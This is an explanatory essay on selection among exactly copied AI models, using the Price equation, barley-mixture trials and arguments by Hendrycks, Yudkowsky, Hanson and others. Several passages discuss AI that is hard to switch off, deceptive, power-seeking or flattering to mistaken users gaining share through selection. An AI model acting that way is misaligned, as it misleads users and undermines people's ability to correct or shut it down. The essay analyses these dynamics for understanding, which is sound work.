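# Selection among existing AI models when copying is exact

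## Exact copies, existing differences and selection

An AI model is a file of numbers, and whoever holds the file can copy it without error. The offspring of living things differ a little from their parents, and the helpful differences spread over many generations. A population of AI models can change even without copying errors, because many different models are in use at the same time and some gain users and computing power faster than others. This can shift the mix of AI in use, and with it the average behaviour, while each model stays exactly as it was. Biologists call this kind of change selection. Some writers conclude that AI models cannot evolve as living populations do because they copy perfectly, but selection can act on differences that already exist.

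### Weights, instances and configurations

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training consists of adjusting the weights when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. For a leading model, the first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training leaves the developer with a very long list of numbers that determine how likely the model is to produce each possible output for a given input.

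Training a model is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. To serve its users, a company loads the same file of weights onto many machines, and each running copy is an instance of the model. Many instances can run at once. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents simultaneously on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. Two instances may produce very different text because they receive different requests and because most systems choose their words partly at random, but answering requests doesn't change the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, describes the files in service as stable over millions of requests. If a developer trains the model further, the result is a second file with different weights, which counts here as a different model.

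Users rarely interact with a model's weights (its trained numbers) alone. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents to find out where a model ends and a system begins. They define a model as the weights plus the architecture (the plan by which the units connect), and a system as the model plus everything around it, such as the interface. By that definition, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window and web access. The system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the operator places before the user's input, is also outside the model.

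These surroundings can change behaviour a great deal. Sun and colleagues recount how a Chinese court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the components around the model had drawn out the behaviour. Here, a configuration means a fixed set of weights together with the system prompt, tools and settings it is deployed with. A prompt is text and a setting is a value, so an operator can copy a configuration as exactly as a file of weights. An operator who rewrites the prompt creates a new configuration, even if the weights stay the same.

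### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for whether a population can evolve by natural selection comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), he removed the biological detail from Darwin's argument and kept three principles, each of which has a plain counterpart among AI models.

1. Variation: individuals differ in form or behaviour. Two chat models on sale in the same month may differ in how often they agree with a user who is wrong.
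2. Differential fitness: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates. If customers like the more agreeable model better, its operator starts more instances of it, and the other model loses ground.
3. Heritability: offspring resemble their parents in whatever made the parents succeed. Each new instance of the agreeable model loads the same weights, so it is exactly as agreeable as the one before.

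Lewontin's 1970 heritability principle requires a correlation between parents and offspring in how much each contributes to later generations. A 1985 version, which the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* reprints, requires offspring to resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. Exact copying satisfies either version about as well as anything could, at least while the conditions that favor a trait last. The three principles also require differences to exist, regardless of how they arose. Selection can therefore begin among existing types that are copied exactly, though it stops if only one type remains.

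Applying the principles to AI requires a definition of reproduction, and writers define it differently. Lo and Zhao treat the running instance as the individual. Instances that share weights form a lineage, which replicates when people deploy more of it, so almost every new individual is an exact copy. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) takes the whole trained model as the organism. In that scheme a model reproduces when people make a successor to it by training it further, training a new model on its outputs, or building the next generation, and almost every successor differs in some way from its parent. Exact copying is therefore an interesting problem only if one counts instances, as Lo and Zhao do, or uses some other measure of how much each model is used.

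### Where differences come from, and what happens to them

Arguments about AI evolution often fail to separate how new traits arise from how existing types become more or less common. In biology, new traits begin with mutation. The term can also apply to AI if it covers any change, accidental or deliberate, that gives a copy a heritable trait its original lacked, such as retraining a model or rewriting its prompt. Sorting is the process by which some types grow and others shrink, given the differences already present, which biologists call standing variation. Exact copying prevents accidental mutation during copying but does not affect sorting.

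Suppose model A checks with the user before an irreversible step, such as deleting files, in 90% of cases, and model B does so in 50%. If each does half of all the work, the average rate of checking is 70%. If A's use then doubles while B's stays level, A does two thirds of the work and the average rises to about 77%, though neither model has changed. Suppose instead that the shares stay equal, but B's developer replaces B with a retrained version that checks in 75% of cases. The average then rises to 82.5%. Someone who tracks only the average can't tell whether it rose because a new version was introduced or because the existing models' shares of the work changed.

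The same separation runs through the theoretical work. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three ways in which a population can adapt after its environment changes. In the case they call Darwinian, each lineage has a fixed behaviour, and the population adapts only because the better-suited lineages become more common. With two lineages, whose behaviours are f₁ and f₂ and whose shares of the population are q and 1 − q, the average behaviour is

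q f₁ + (1 − q) f₂

and since f₁ and f₂ never move, q has to do all the work. Novelty comes in only with their other two cases. In the Lamarckian case individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, and in the agent-directed case they also generate variants of themselves and keep the best.

Dalla Riva draws the line in a different place, with a similar result. He treats the adjustment of weights within one training run as development, like the growth of an embryo. Selection begins with finished models, which people copy, keep in service or abandon. Dalla Riva is rightly cautious about how far the formal theory applies to AI models. Its assumptions include that a model's success does not depend on which rivals it faces, and that the demands on models stay roughly constant for a while. Small laboratory models come closer to meeting these assumptions than commercial products do.

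Evolutionary theory also allows for selection without new variation. Harris (2026) notes in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that under R. A. Fisher's classical fundamental theorem of natural selection (1930), average fitness rises steadily precisely when there is no mutation. Harris adds that people will, at least at first, decide which AI systems receive computing power, and so which lineages grow. A population can therefore undergo selection even if its members do not actively spread themselves.

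### A bag of mixed seed

If a farmer picks the black grains out of a bag of mixed barley and sows the rest, next year's bag will be paler, even though no grain has changed colour. The mix can also change without any picking. If the farmer sows all the seed and takes next year's seed from the whole harvest, the kinds whose plants produce more grain will make up a larger share of the new bag.

Agronomists have run this experiment with real barley, which suits it because the plant fertilises itself, so that a variety breeds nearly true. The Danish researcher Jens Sandfær, in *Virkningen af det naturlige udvalg ved forædlingsarbejdet med selvbefrugtende kornarter* (a study of natural selection in the breeding of self-fertilising cereals), reviews the best-known trial, which Harlan and Martini published in 1938. They mixed eleven varieties that are easy to tell apart, in proportions meant to give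 each 9.1% of the plants, and sent the mixture to ten stations in the United States. Each station sowed its own harvest again year after year, for between four and twelve years. Five of the ten ended up like this:

| Station | Years | Leading variety | Share of plants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moro, Oregon | 10 | White Smyrna | 97.8% |
| Arlington, Virginia | 4 | Coast and Trebi, counted together | 89.2% |
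| Davis, California | 4 | Coast and Trebi, counted together | 72.4% |
| Ithaca, New York | 12 | Manchuria | 68.6% |
| St. Paul, Minnesota | 10 | Hannchen | 61.0% |

Every station started with the same seed mixture, but the variety that came to dominate differed from place to place. Manchuria made up more than two thirds of the field at Ithaca but had almost disappeared at six other stations. A variety's success in the mixture was also a poor guide to its value as a crop. At St. Paul, Hannchen became the most common variety in the mixture, although farmers in the area mostly grew Manchuria.

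A later trial at Davis, which Sandfær also reviews, shows this more clearly because the researchers knew how much each variety yielded when grown alone. Four varieties began with about a quarter of the plants each in 1933. By 1948 Atlas had about 88%. Vaughn, which yielded 7% more than Atlas when grown alone, had fallen to 0.4%, and Hero, which yielded 5% more, to 0.7%. With Atlas's solo yield set at 100, the average solo yield, weighted by each variety's share of the field, fell from 103 to just over 100 in fifteen years. The typical plant therefore belonged to a lower-yielding variety than at the start, although no variety had got worse. Vaughn and Hero were also the most resistant to the leaf diseases that appeared during the trial. On these grounds, Suneson and Stevens (1953), in *Studies With Bulked Hybrid Populations of Barley*, warned plant breeders that a variety's survival in a mixture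 may have nothing to do with its yield or disease resistance.

The particular results for barley do not transfer to AI models, because barley plants compete for light and soil while AI models compete for customers and chips, but the arithmetic of selection does. Selection can change a population's average a great deal using only the types present at the start. It favours whatever makes a type spread, which may not be what the farmer wanted.

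### The debate since 2023

That last possibility is why people concerned with AI safety took up the subject. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, set off much of the current discussion. Hendrycks argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because companies and militaries under competitive pressure will adopt whatever works best and loosen their oversight. The most influential AI systems would then tend to have traits that their makers never wanted, such as deceiving people or seeking power. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, and implies no motive. In one of the paper's examples, one AI is easy to switch off and another is so entangled in daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance.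 The second is more likely to remain in use, whether or not anyone designed it to be hard to remove.

To show that the theory applies, Hendrycks went through Lewontin's conditions under slightly different names. Variation would come from the many developers and users who want AI agents for different purposes. Differential fitness would arise because people adopt some products more than others. Hendrycks replaced heritability with "retention", a looser requirement that later versions resemble earlier ones, and treated it as plainly met because developers can copy information directly from one agent to the next. He wrote that an AI could "multiply itself perfectly without limit".

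The paper's account of fast evolution also relies on new variants. Hendrycks imagines agents that edit their own code, perhaps thousands of times an hour, so that millions of generations might fit into one human lifetime. In that scenario variants arise and are selected together, so he had little need to separate the two processes. Selection alone is enough for the agent that is hard to switch off to gain on its rival, but rapid change into something the designers would not recognise requires a supply of new variants. How bad the outcome would be depends on a further claim, that harmful traits are the ones that spread, which the 2023 paper supports with argument and analogy more than measurement.

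Some philosophers reply that humans direct AI development too much for it to closely resemble natural selection. Another objection is that perfect copying, which Hendrycks had counted in evolution's favour, leaves no variation for selection to act on.

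## Does exact copying stop evolution?

The argument that exact copying stops evolution is short, and each step in it sounds right.

1. Software copies exactly. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes fast, exact reproduction as one of the most basic features of computer software, provided there is hardware to run the copies.
2. Exact copying produces no new heritable differences.
3. Evolution by natural selection needs heritable differences.
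4. AI models that multiply by exact copying therefore do not evolve.

Exact copying prevents new differences from arising, but it doesn't necessarily stop evolution, because natural selection can also act on existing differences. To conclude that it does, a writer has to assume that the population was uniform at the start or count only the production of new types as evolution. Some definitions do the latter. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (2024) begins from the claim that evolution by natural selection requires "the generation of heritable variation", whereas Lewontin's principles require only that individuals differ.

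In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) applies the argument to AI weights, asking whether a language model could count as alive under a Darwinian definition, which requires reproduction, heritable variation and differences in reproductive success. Of the five ways of reproducing that Hintze compares, only copying the weight file has no source of variation. Hintze concludes that a model that copies its own file replicates but cannot evolve.

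Hintze also gives a reason to expect exact copying to prevail. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection favours types that make fewer errors. In living things the error rate stops falling before it reaches zero, because accurate copying takes resources and because random drift outweighs the benefit of further small improvements. A program that can simply copy its own file has no such lower limit. Evolution among digital replicators would therefore tend to end itself by selecting for exact copying.

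This reasoning is sound for one model and its descendants, but it fails once there are two models. Hintze's own introduction cites the ecological principle that two species cannot stably share one niche. One species can drive out another without either mutating, just as one AI model can take another's customers without either changing. Lo and Zhao call that kind of change Darwinian, so the disagreement is partly about what that word means. It is also about how much selection can do without new variation, a question that predates language models.

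### Machines designed not to evolve

Engineers first worked through the argument in nanotechnology, the proposed use of tiny machines to build objects atom by atom. Some designs called for machines that copy themselves, and a population of these machines might evolve out of control. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) treat the ability to evolve as a safety fault. They expect evolvable hardware to gain capabilities faster than centrally planned hardware, which makes it tempting to build and dangerous to release.

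Freitas and Merkle's remedy is strict replication fidelity. The machines should reproduce asexually, because sex mixes designs, and should build the same design in every generation. Each machine could also run a checksum, a short number computed from its building instructions, and stop building or destroy itself if the number was wrong. The designs should also be brittle, so that a small error produces a machine that doesn't work at all and can't pass the error on.

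But perfect instructions do not guarantee perfect machines. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from C. Phoenix that a badly built robot arm might tend to build other arms with the same fault, even though the blueprint never changed. They also quote the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change in DNA. For AI models, the counterpart would be anything passed from one instance to the next outside the weights, such as notes an agent leaves for its successor. An operator who wants exact copying has to keep the whole configuration unchanged, including any such notes.

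Freitas and Merkle borrow the terms "unit of evolution" and "unit of selection". A unit of evolution multiplies, produces offspring like itself and occasionally produces offspring that differ. A replicator that never produces different offspring is only a unit of selection, and they conclude that evolution by natural selection cannot then occur. But they also write that natural selection works on objects of different types whose inherited differences affect how well they survive or reproduce. Two designs that both copy themselves exactly can differ in this way. If one builds copies twice as fast as the other, it will soon make up most of the population. Freitas and Merkle's recommendation avoids this problem because it allows only one design.

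### Yudkowsky's list of conditions

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, put the argument in quantitative form. He was answering Perry Metzger, who had written that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky wanted to know how much pressure. He used the simplest form of the Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary biology:

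change in average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait)

Relative fitness is a type's growth factor divided by the average growth factor of the population. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and it is small if either varies little. Because only relative fitness matters, a trait that helps everyone equally does not spread. Yudkowsky's example is a gene whose carrier saves the whole species from extinction. The gene becomes no more common, because all the other genotypes benefit just as much.

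Yudkowsky then considered a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the instructions inside every self-copying device. With suitable encryption, changing a single bit would scramble all the instructions, so a copying error could not produce a slightly different design. Errors in building a device would not be inherited either, because each new device would receive the original encrypted instructions. He concluded that such devices would hardly evolve.

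The post ends with a list of everything needed for selection pressure to build up and produce complex adaptations. The left column of the table below paraphrases the list, and the other two columns apply it to AI models.

| Yudkowsky's condition | Many instances of one model | Several different models, each copied exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Entities that replicate | Yes | Yes |
| Substantial variation in traits | No | Yes, if the models differ enough |
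| Substantial variation in reproduction | Only by chance | Yes, if use of some grows faster |
| A lasting correlation between traits and reproduction | No | Possibly, depending on what users and operators prefer |
| Accurate inheritance over many generations | Yes | Yes |
| Frequent births that replace much of the population | Yes | Yes |
| All of the above through many rounds | No | Only while different models remain |

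Accurate inheritance is one of the conditions for evolution, so exact copying favours evolution here. The encrypted devices do not meet the conditions because they all carry the same instructions, so their traits do not vary. A mixed population of equally faithful copiers would have that variation.

Yudkowsky used companies to explain why accurate copying matters. Companies compete, fail and sometimes create spin-offs, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, since much of a company's character comes from a few executives, who cannot be copied. If great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble their great-great-grandparents, selection from more than four generations back has no remaining effect. DNA is copied far more accurately, with about one error per hundred million letters per generation, and a file of model weights is copied more accurately still.

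The list leaves out new variation. *[SEQ RERUN] No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, a summary of the post that the forum LessWrong reprinted in 2011, adds "continuing sources of new variation". That addition is right for explaining complex adaptations, which Yudkowsky had in mind, but a change in the proportions of existing types requires much less.

### Changing a mixture and building an adaptation

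Natural selection builds things with many interdependent parts, such as an eye or an immune system, in sequence. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene that gives its carriers a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread. A second gene that depends on the first is not useful often enough to spread until then. Each step needs a new mutation and a stable record of the earlier steps. Perfect copying keeps the record but supplies no mutations, so the sequence stops once selection has used up the differences among existing types.

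Yudkowsky contrasted this process with what he called a once-off winnowing. Stars that explode soon after they form are less likely to be in the sky at any given time, so the visible stars are a selected group. But long-lived stars do not pass their longevity on to new stars, and astronomers do not expect to find intricate machinery inside them that keeps them burning. Companies are an intermediate case. Bankruptcy removes the incompetent ones, but people design the complicated features of those that survive.

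He measured the difference in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Complex features of a company take hundreds of bits to specify, and human intelligence supplies nearly all of them. Whether the company went bankrupt adds only a few. The same measure applies to a mixture of AI models. If eight models start with equal shares and one takes over completely, selection has supplied three bits, because three yes-or-no choices pick out one of eight. With a thousand equally common configurations, selection could supply about ten. Training supplied the billions of numbers in the winning model's weights.

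The fidelity argument is therefore correct that selection can't build new abilities when copying is exact. If no model in use can carry out an elaborate deception, exact copying and selection will not produce one that can. But if one model in eight can do it, selection may spread that ability through most of the AI in use or nearly eliminate it. Such a shift may matter as much to the people affected as the appearance of a new ability.

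Selection also reduces the variation it depends on. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) notes that natural selection alone makes a population more uniform over time, and that living things restore variety through mutation and genetic recombination. It adds that modern AI systems do not naturally generate heritable variation, because many are single, monolithic models, and it proposes deliberately adding mutations to a swarm of models.

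### Goals that last for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. When people die, later readers have to guess from their writings how they would have judged new cases. An institution could store an AI mind as a file and run an exact copy of it whenever it needed a ruling on a new case.

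Exact copying relies on digital error correction. Computer memory occasionally turns a 0 into a 1, but storing every bit several times makes it possible to go by the majority. If each stored bit independently has a 1% chance of error, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage. Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar method for computation, in which several pieces of hardware carry out each part of the calculation and the most common result becomes the input to the next part. The extra work is modest, since a calculation of *w* operations grows to roughly *w* log *w*.

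These methods rely on the numbers being discrete, as they are in almost all current AI systems, and on errors occurring independently. A meteor that destroys a computer damages every bit at once, so the institution would also have to keep copies in distant places. With those precautions, accidental mutation is a negligible source of change, so the copying half of the argument is very strong.

Finnveden and colleagues note, however, that error correction does not guarantee stable goals. It ensures that a program stores its data correctly and runs as written. But an AI system that acts in the world must also learn, and learning may change its goals if they are not cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking, even when it processes new information correctly. Error correction would then preserve the changed goals as accurately as it would have preserved the original ones. To limit this goal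 drift, the institution could reset its systems often, consult a fresh copy of the original, or give the same decision to several copies and follow the majority.

Finnveden and colleagues ask whether something like a computer virus could arise through natural selection, without a designer. Biological diseases evolve because DNA and RNA are occasionally miscopied, but error correction would reduce the chance of miscopying an AI system to effectively zero. They grant that some variation would remain, because the institution would run different AI systems in different settings and with different past inputs, but they expect it to be relatively small. They rely on supervision and testing to catch any bug that seems to be copying itself.

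Their larger conclusion depends on more than exact copying. In the main scenario, one institution holds uncontested military and economic power and can stop competitors from arising. The paper also mentions a world in which AI systems' final goals don't affect how well they gain resources and influence, so no set of goals outcompetes another. Either condition would keep selection from changing which goals prevail, but exact copying guarantees neither. Without them, two lines of AI systems could each keep their goals intact for a million years while one grew to a thousand times the size of the other. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a later statement of the case, makes the narrower point that perfect replication could keep a digital mind's exact values unchanged indefinitely, but copies of that mind could still become a larger or smaller share of the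 population.

### The lawyer who works for least

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes how selection among exact copies might work. In its scenario, scientists learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it, which Hanson calls an upload, on a computer. The upload would think and act like the person scanned, and anyone with the hardware could copy it at once, complete with adult skills.

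Hanson, an economist, asked who would be copied most. His example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. She will agree to a copy if it can expect to earn enough, after repaying a loan for its hardware, for its life to be worth living. Every upload has some minimum income of this kind. Each new lawyer adds competition and lowers pay, so uploads with high minimums stop making copies while those with low minimums continue. Pay falls until it is close to the lowest minimum, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers are then copies of the upload who will accept it.

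Suppose three uploaded lawyers will copy themselves only while a contract pays at least $60, $40 and $15 respectively. Their average minimum is about $38. If copies of the $15 lawyer come to make up 98% of the profession and copies of the other two make up 1% each, the average falls below $16, even though no lawyer's minimum has changed.

Hanson argued that the dominant values would soon be those of the few original uploads with the most extreme values, who were willing to work for the lowest wages. After that, values could change only as fast as people's values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. Selection would therefore act first on the differences present at the start, and later act only on new ones as they arise. Hanson also saw accurate copying as a strength of the process, because an upload's copy begins with all of the upload's values, whereas parents pass theirs on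 to children unreliably.

The scenario has limits as a guide to AI models. Uploads keep learning after being copied, so two copies become different, unlike two instances with fixed weights. Uploads also decide whether to multiply, whereas companies decide how many instances of a model to run. Hanson acknowledged that governments might forbid copying, and that a large family of near-identical minds might do badly in creative trades. Still, exact copying does not prevent selection. The uploads differ at the start, and their differences affect how many copies they make, so the population's average traits change.

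### A rare type at the frontier

In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom allowed that the listed conditions might be necessary for complex structures to evolve, but added that evolution can have important results without any new complexity. One of his examples is a population of nanorobots that copy themselves until a separate circuit switches copying off. If a mutation gave one robot offspring without a working circuit, their numbers could grow exponentially, so a single step of selection would be enough to cause a disaster.

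That case still needs one mutation, so exact copying would prevent it. Bostrom's other example, the space colonists in Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), needs no mutation. The paper models how civilisations might spread between the stars. Colonists settle around a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards stars further out. If nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, whoever arrives first can use them. Colonists who linger, or spend their resources on anything other than the next launch, fall behind. In the long run, only those whose strategy gives the highest sustainable average speed remain near the leading edge.

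Bostrom observed that such colonists might gain little in complexity as they spread. Yet a type that was very rare at the beginning could eventually dominate the frontier. Its strategy has to exist at the start, and its descendants have to keep to it, which exact copying would ensure. Nobody has to intend this result, but it does require lasting differences in speed. It also applies only to the frontier, since slower colonists may still hold the stars behind it.

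Finnveden and colleagues describe space colonisation in which every expedition has stable values and remains faithful to the original, and they cite Hanson's paper as an alternative to this picture. The two pictures are compatible. Faithful copying keeps the expeditions' values the same if they start the same, but it also preserves any initial differences, and selection can act on those that affect how fast the expeditions spread.

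### When the differences are small

Yudkowsky had a stronger objection than the one based on copying fidelity, and it also applies to mixed populations. The Price equation depends on covariance, which can be tiny even when two quantities are almost perfectly correlated. In his example, one quantity ranges from 0 to 9 and the other only from 50.0001 to 50.0009. Each may predict the other very well, but the second varies so little that selection has almost no effect. A designer who cannot make every device identical can still keep the differences between them very small.

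He applied this to the prion-like faults that encryption cannot prevent. Suppose a normal device copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a lucky, heritable assembly error lets another do so every 999.99999 seconds. The faster type would need about 100 million doublings, or more than 3,000 years, to get one doubling ahead. After about 270 doublings, a single device would have more descendants than there are atoms in the visible universe, so the devices would run out of material long before the advantage made any practical difference.

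The same reasoning applies to AI models. In the earlier example of two models that check with the user in 90% and 50% of cases, doubling the use of the more careful one raised the average by almost seven percentage points. If the rates had been 71% and 69%, the same doubling would have raised the average by a third of a percentage point. Every copy is exact in both cases, but the second change is twenty times smaller because the gap between the models is twenty times smaller.

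## The Price equation when every copy is exact

Yudkowsky's version of the Price equation contains only a covariance. The full equation, which George Price published in 1970 and generalised in 1972, has a second term for differences between originals and their copies. Exact copying makes the second term zero and leaves the covariance unchanged.

### Deriving the equation

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the equation by comparing an earlier set of things with a later set and tracing each later thing back to an earlier one. Here the two sets are the AI models in use at the start and end of some period. Model i begins with a share sᵢ of all use. It has a trait zᵢ, such as how often it agrees with a user who is wrong, and a growth factor wᵢ, which is its use at the end divided by its use at the start. Σ means the sum over all models, Δ means "change in",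 and a prime (′) marks a value at the end of the period.

1. The average trait and the average growth factor at the start, weighted by share, are

   z̄ = Σ sᵢzᵢ and w̄ = Σ sᵢwᵢ

2. Total use grows by the factor w̄, so a model keeps its share only if it grows as fast as the average:

   s′ᵢ = sᵢwᵢ / w̄

3. Whatever descends from model i has the trait z′ᵢ = zᵢ + Δzᵢ. The change in the average is therefore

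   Δz̄ = Σ s′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σ sᵢzᵢ

4. Adding and subtracting Σ s′ᵢzᵢ splits this into two sums. One contains the changes in share and the other the changes in trait:

   Δz̄ = Σ (s′ᵢ − sᵢ)zᵢ + Σ s′ᵢΔzᵢ

5. Putting the formula for s′ᵢ into the first sum gives (Σ sᵢwᵢzᵢ − w̄z̄) / w̄. The part in brackets is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of covariance. The second sum becomes Σ sᵢwᵢΔzᵢ / w̄. With E for a share-weighted average, the result is

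   Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

The first part is the selection term and the second is the transmission term. The equation assumes very little about the population. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) lists four requirements: an earlier population, a later one, the trait of each member, and a record of which earlier member each later one came from. It also cites Price's view that selection can act on collections of inanimate objects.

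Demographers use the same split. One country may have a higher death rate than another partly because it has more old people and partly because people of the same age die more often there. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, shows that this method and the Price equation are both cases of the product rule, which divides the change in a product into a part for each factor. The factors are the age groups' shares of the population and their death rates in demography, and the models' shares of use and their traits in selection among AI models.

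### Four models over one period

Suppose a market has four models. The trait is the rate at which each agrees with a mistaken user.

| Model | Share at start | Rate of agreeing | Growth factor | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.357 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.295 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.214 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.134 |

The average rate at the start is 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.220. The average growth factor is 0.40 + 0.33 + 0.24 + 0.15 = 1.12, so total use grows by 12%. The average product of growth factor and rate is 0.268. The covariance is therefore 0.268 − 1.12 × 0.220 = 0.0216, and dividing by 1.12 gives a selection term of 0.0193. The average rate rises from 0.220 to 0.239, but no model's weights have changed, so an auditor who tested the four models before and after the period would get the same result for each model both times.

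Model 1 handled as much work at the end as at the start, and its share fell only because the others grew. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, points out that competition for limited resources appears nowhere in the equation. Selection occurs even when every line is growing, as long as the lines grow at different rates. Selection can therefore occur in a growing AI market before use of any product starts to shrink.

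### The term that exact copying removes

When every copy is exact, each Δzᵢ is zero, and so is the transmission term. The covariance then gives the total change, as in the case of unchanging values in Frank's later paper *The Price equation program* (2018). Exact copying does not restrict the shares, the traits or the growth factors. The covariance is zero only if the models all have the same trait, they all grow at the same rate, or growth and the trait happen to be uncorrelated.

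The trait must be something that a copy keeps. Frank says the second term, the transmission term, covers everything except selection, including lightning strikes and new sources of food. How often a model agrees with mistaken users depends on both its weights and the users. If model 3 attracted users who argue more stubbornly, its recorded rate might rise from 0.30 to 0.35 with the same weights, and that rise would appear in the transmission term. Putting the same fixed set of test questions to every model in the same configuration avoids this problem. Frank recommends looking for traits that stay stable, because they make the equation simplest.

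Exact copying also settles an ambiguity in the equation. Suppose that, during the same period, the developer of model 4 replaces it with a retrained version that agrees in 40% of cases instead of 60%. The retrained version is a different model, but its use descends from model 4's. The selection term is still 0.0193. The transmission term is 0.134 × (−0.2) = −0.0268, and the average falls from 0.220 to about 0.213. Frank also gives a second exact form of the equation, which uses the later traits in the covariance:

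Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′) / w̄ + E(Δz)

In this form, selection contributed 0.0125 and retraining −0.0200. The total is the same in both forms, but the split between selection and retraining differs because the model that changed was also the one that grew fastest.

Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, work out when this problem arises. They ask how much the average would have changed without selection, and how much it would have changed if offspring had matched their parents. The two effects add up to the total only if growth and the changes in trait are uncorrelated. Exact copies always meet that condition, because their traits don't change. Okasha and Otsuka also discuss individuals with no descendants, whose change in trait nobody can observe. If a company withdraws an exactly copied model, we still know that the change would have been zero,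 because any further copy would have been identical.

### Fisher's theorem

The trait in the equation can be any number attached to a model, including its growth factor. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, a measure of spread, so the equation becomes

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄ + E(wΔw) / w̄

A variance is never negative, so selection by itself can raise the average growth factor or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. In the four-model example, the variance of the growth factors is also 0.0216. If each model grows at the same rate in the next period, the average growth factor rises from 1.12 to 1.139.

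This is the core of R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which says that the rise in average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness (scaled so that average fitness starts at one). Fisher's version concerns genes. Frank explains in the 2026 paper that Fisher estimated the average effect of each gene on fitness, held those effects constant, and counted only the change from some genes becoming more common. In sexual species, mating breaks up combinations of genes every generation, so part of the variation in fitness does not count toward this rise. Copying a model whole keeps every combination of traits intact, so all the variance between models counts, as long as the growth factors reflect the models and not luck.

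The theorem does not guarantee that average growth will rise. A model's growth factor depends on prices, rivals and how many customers remain to be won, which can all change while its weights stay the same. Exact copying therefore doesn't make the second term zero when the trait is growth itself. If a saturated market took 0.1 off every growth factor in the second period, the average would fall from 1.12 to 1.039, even though selection had added 0.019. Fisher was aware of this. Frank reports that Fisher insisted in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of average fitness. A higher average growth factor also doesn't mean the models are better. In the example, it rises because the models that flatter their users make up a larger share of the total.

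### Users, tokens and other measures

So far "use" has been a single quantity, but companies can count it in several ways, commonly by users or by tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The choice of measure can reverse the result. In the next example, model A agrees with mistaken users at a rate of 0.1 and model B at 0.5.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
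| Users at start (millions) | 80 | 20 | 0.18 |
| Users at end (millions) | 80 | 40 | 0.23 |
| Tokens at start (trillions a month) | 20 | 80 | 0.42 |
| Tokens at end (trillions a month) | 60 | 90 | 0.34 |

Model B, the more agreeable of the two, doubled its users while A's stayed level, so counting by users, selection favoured B and the average rate rose. But A's customers tripled their token use, perhaps because they started running long automated tasks on it, while B's token use grew by only an eighth. Counting by tokens, selection favoured A and the average rate fell. Both results are exact, and neither model's weights changed.

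The equation works with either measure. Gardner explains that the starting weights need not be equal. A biologist may count a large animal for more than a small one, as long as the weights are proportions that add up to one. But the measure must be the same throughout. Combining A's and B's shares of users with their growth in tokens would give a new average of about 0.13, which is not the correct average for either users or tokens.

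The right weight depends on what the average is for. User counts suit an estimate of how many people rely on a flattering model, while token counts are better for estimating how much AI-written text comes from such models. For estimating how often a mistaken person hears "you're right", the right weight is the number of conversations in which the user is mistaken, which neither user counts nor token counts measure directly.

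How we measure the population also depends on what we count as an individual. If the individual is a running instance, as for Lo and Zhao, population size measures computing power, not the number of models. If it is a whole model, as for Dalla Riva, A and B are each half the population and the average rate stays at 0.30. The new users and tokens would not change that average until someone built a successor to one of the models or withdrew one.

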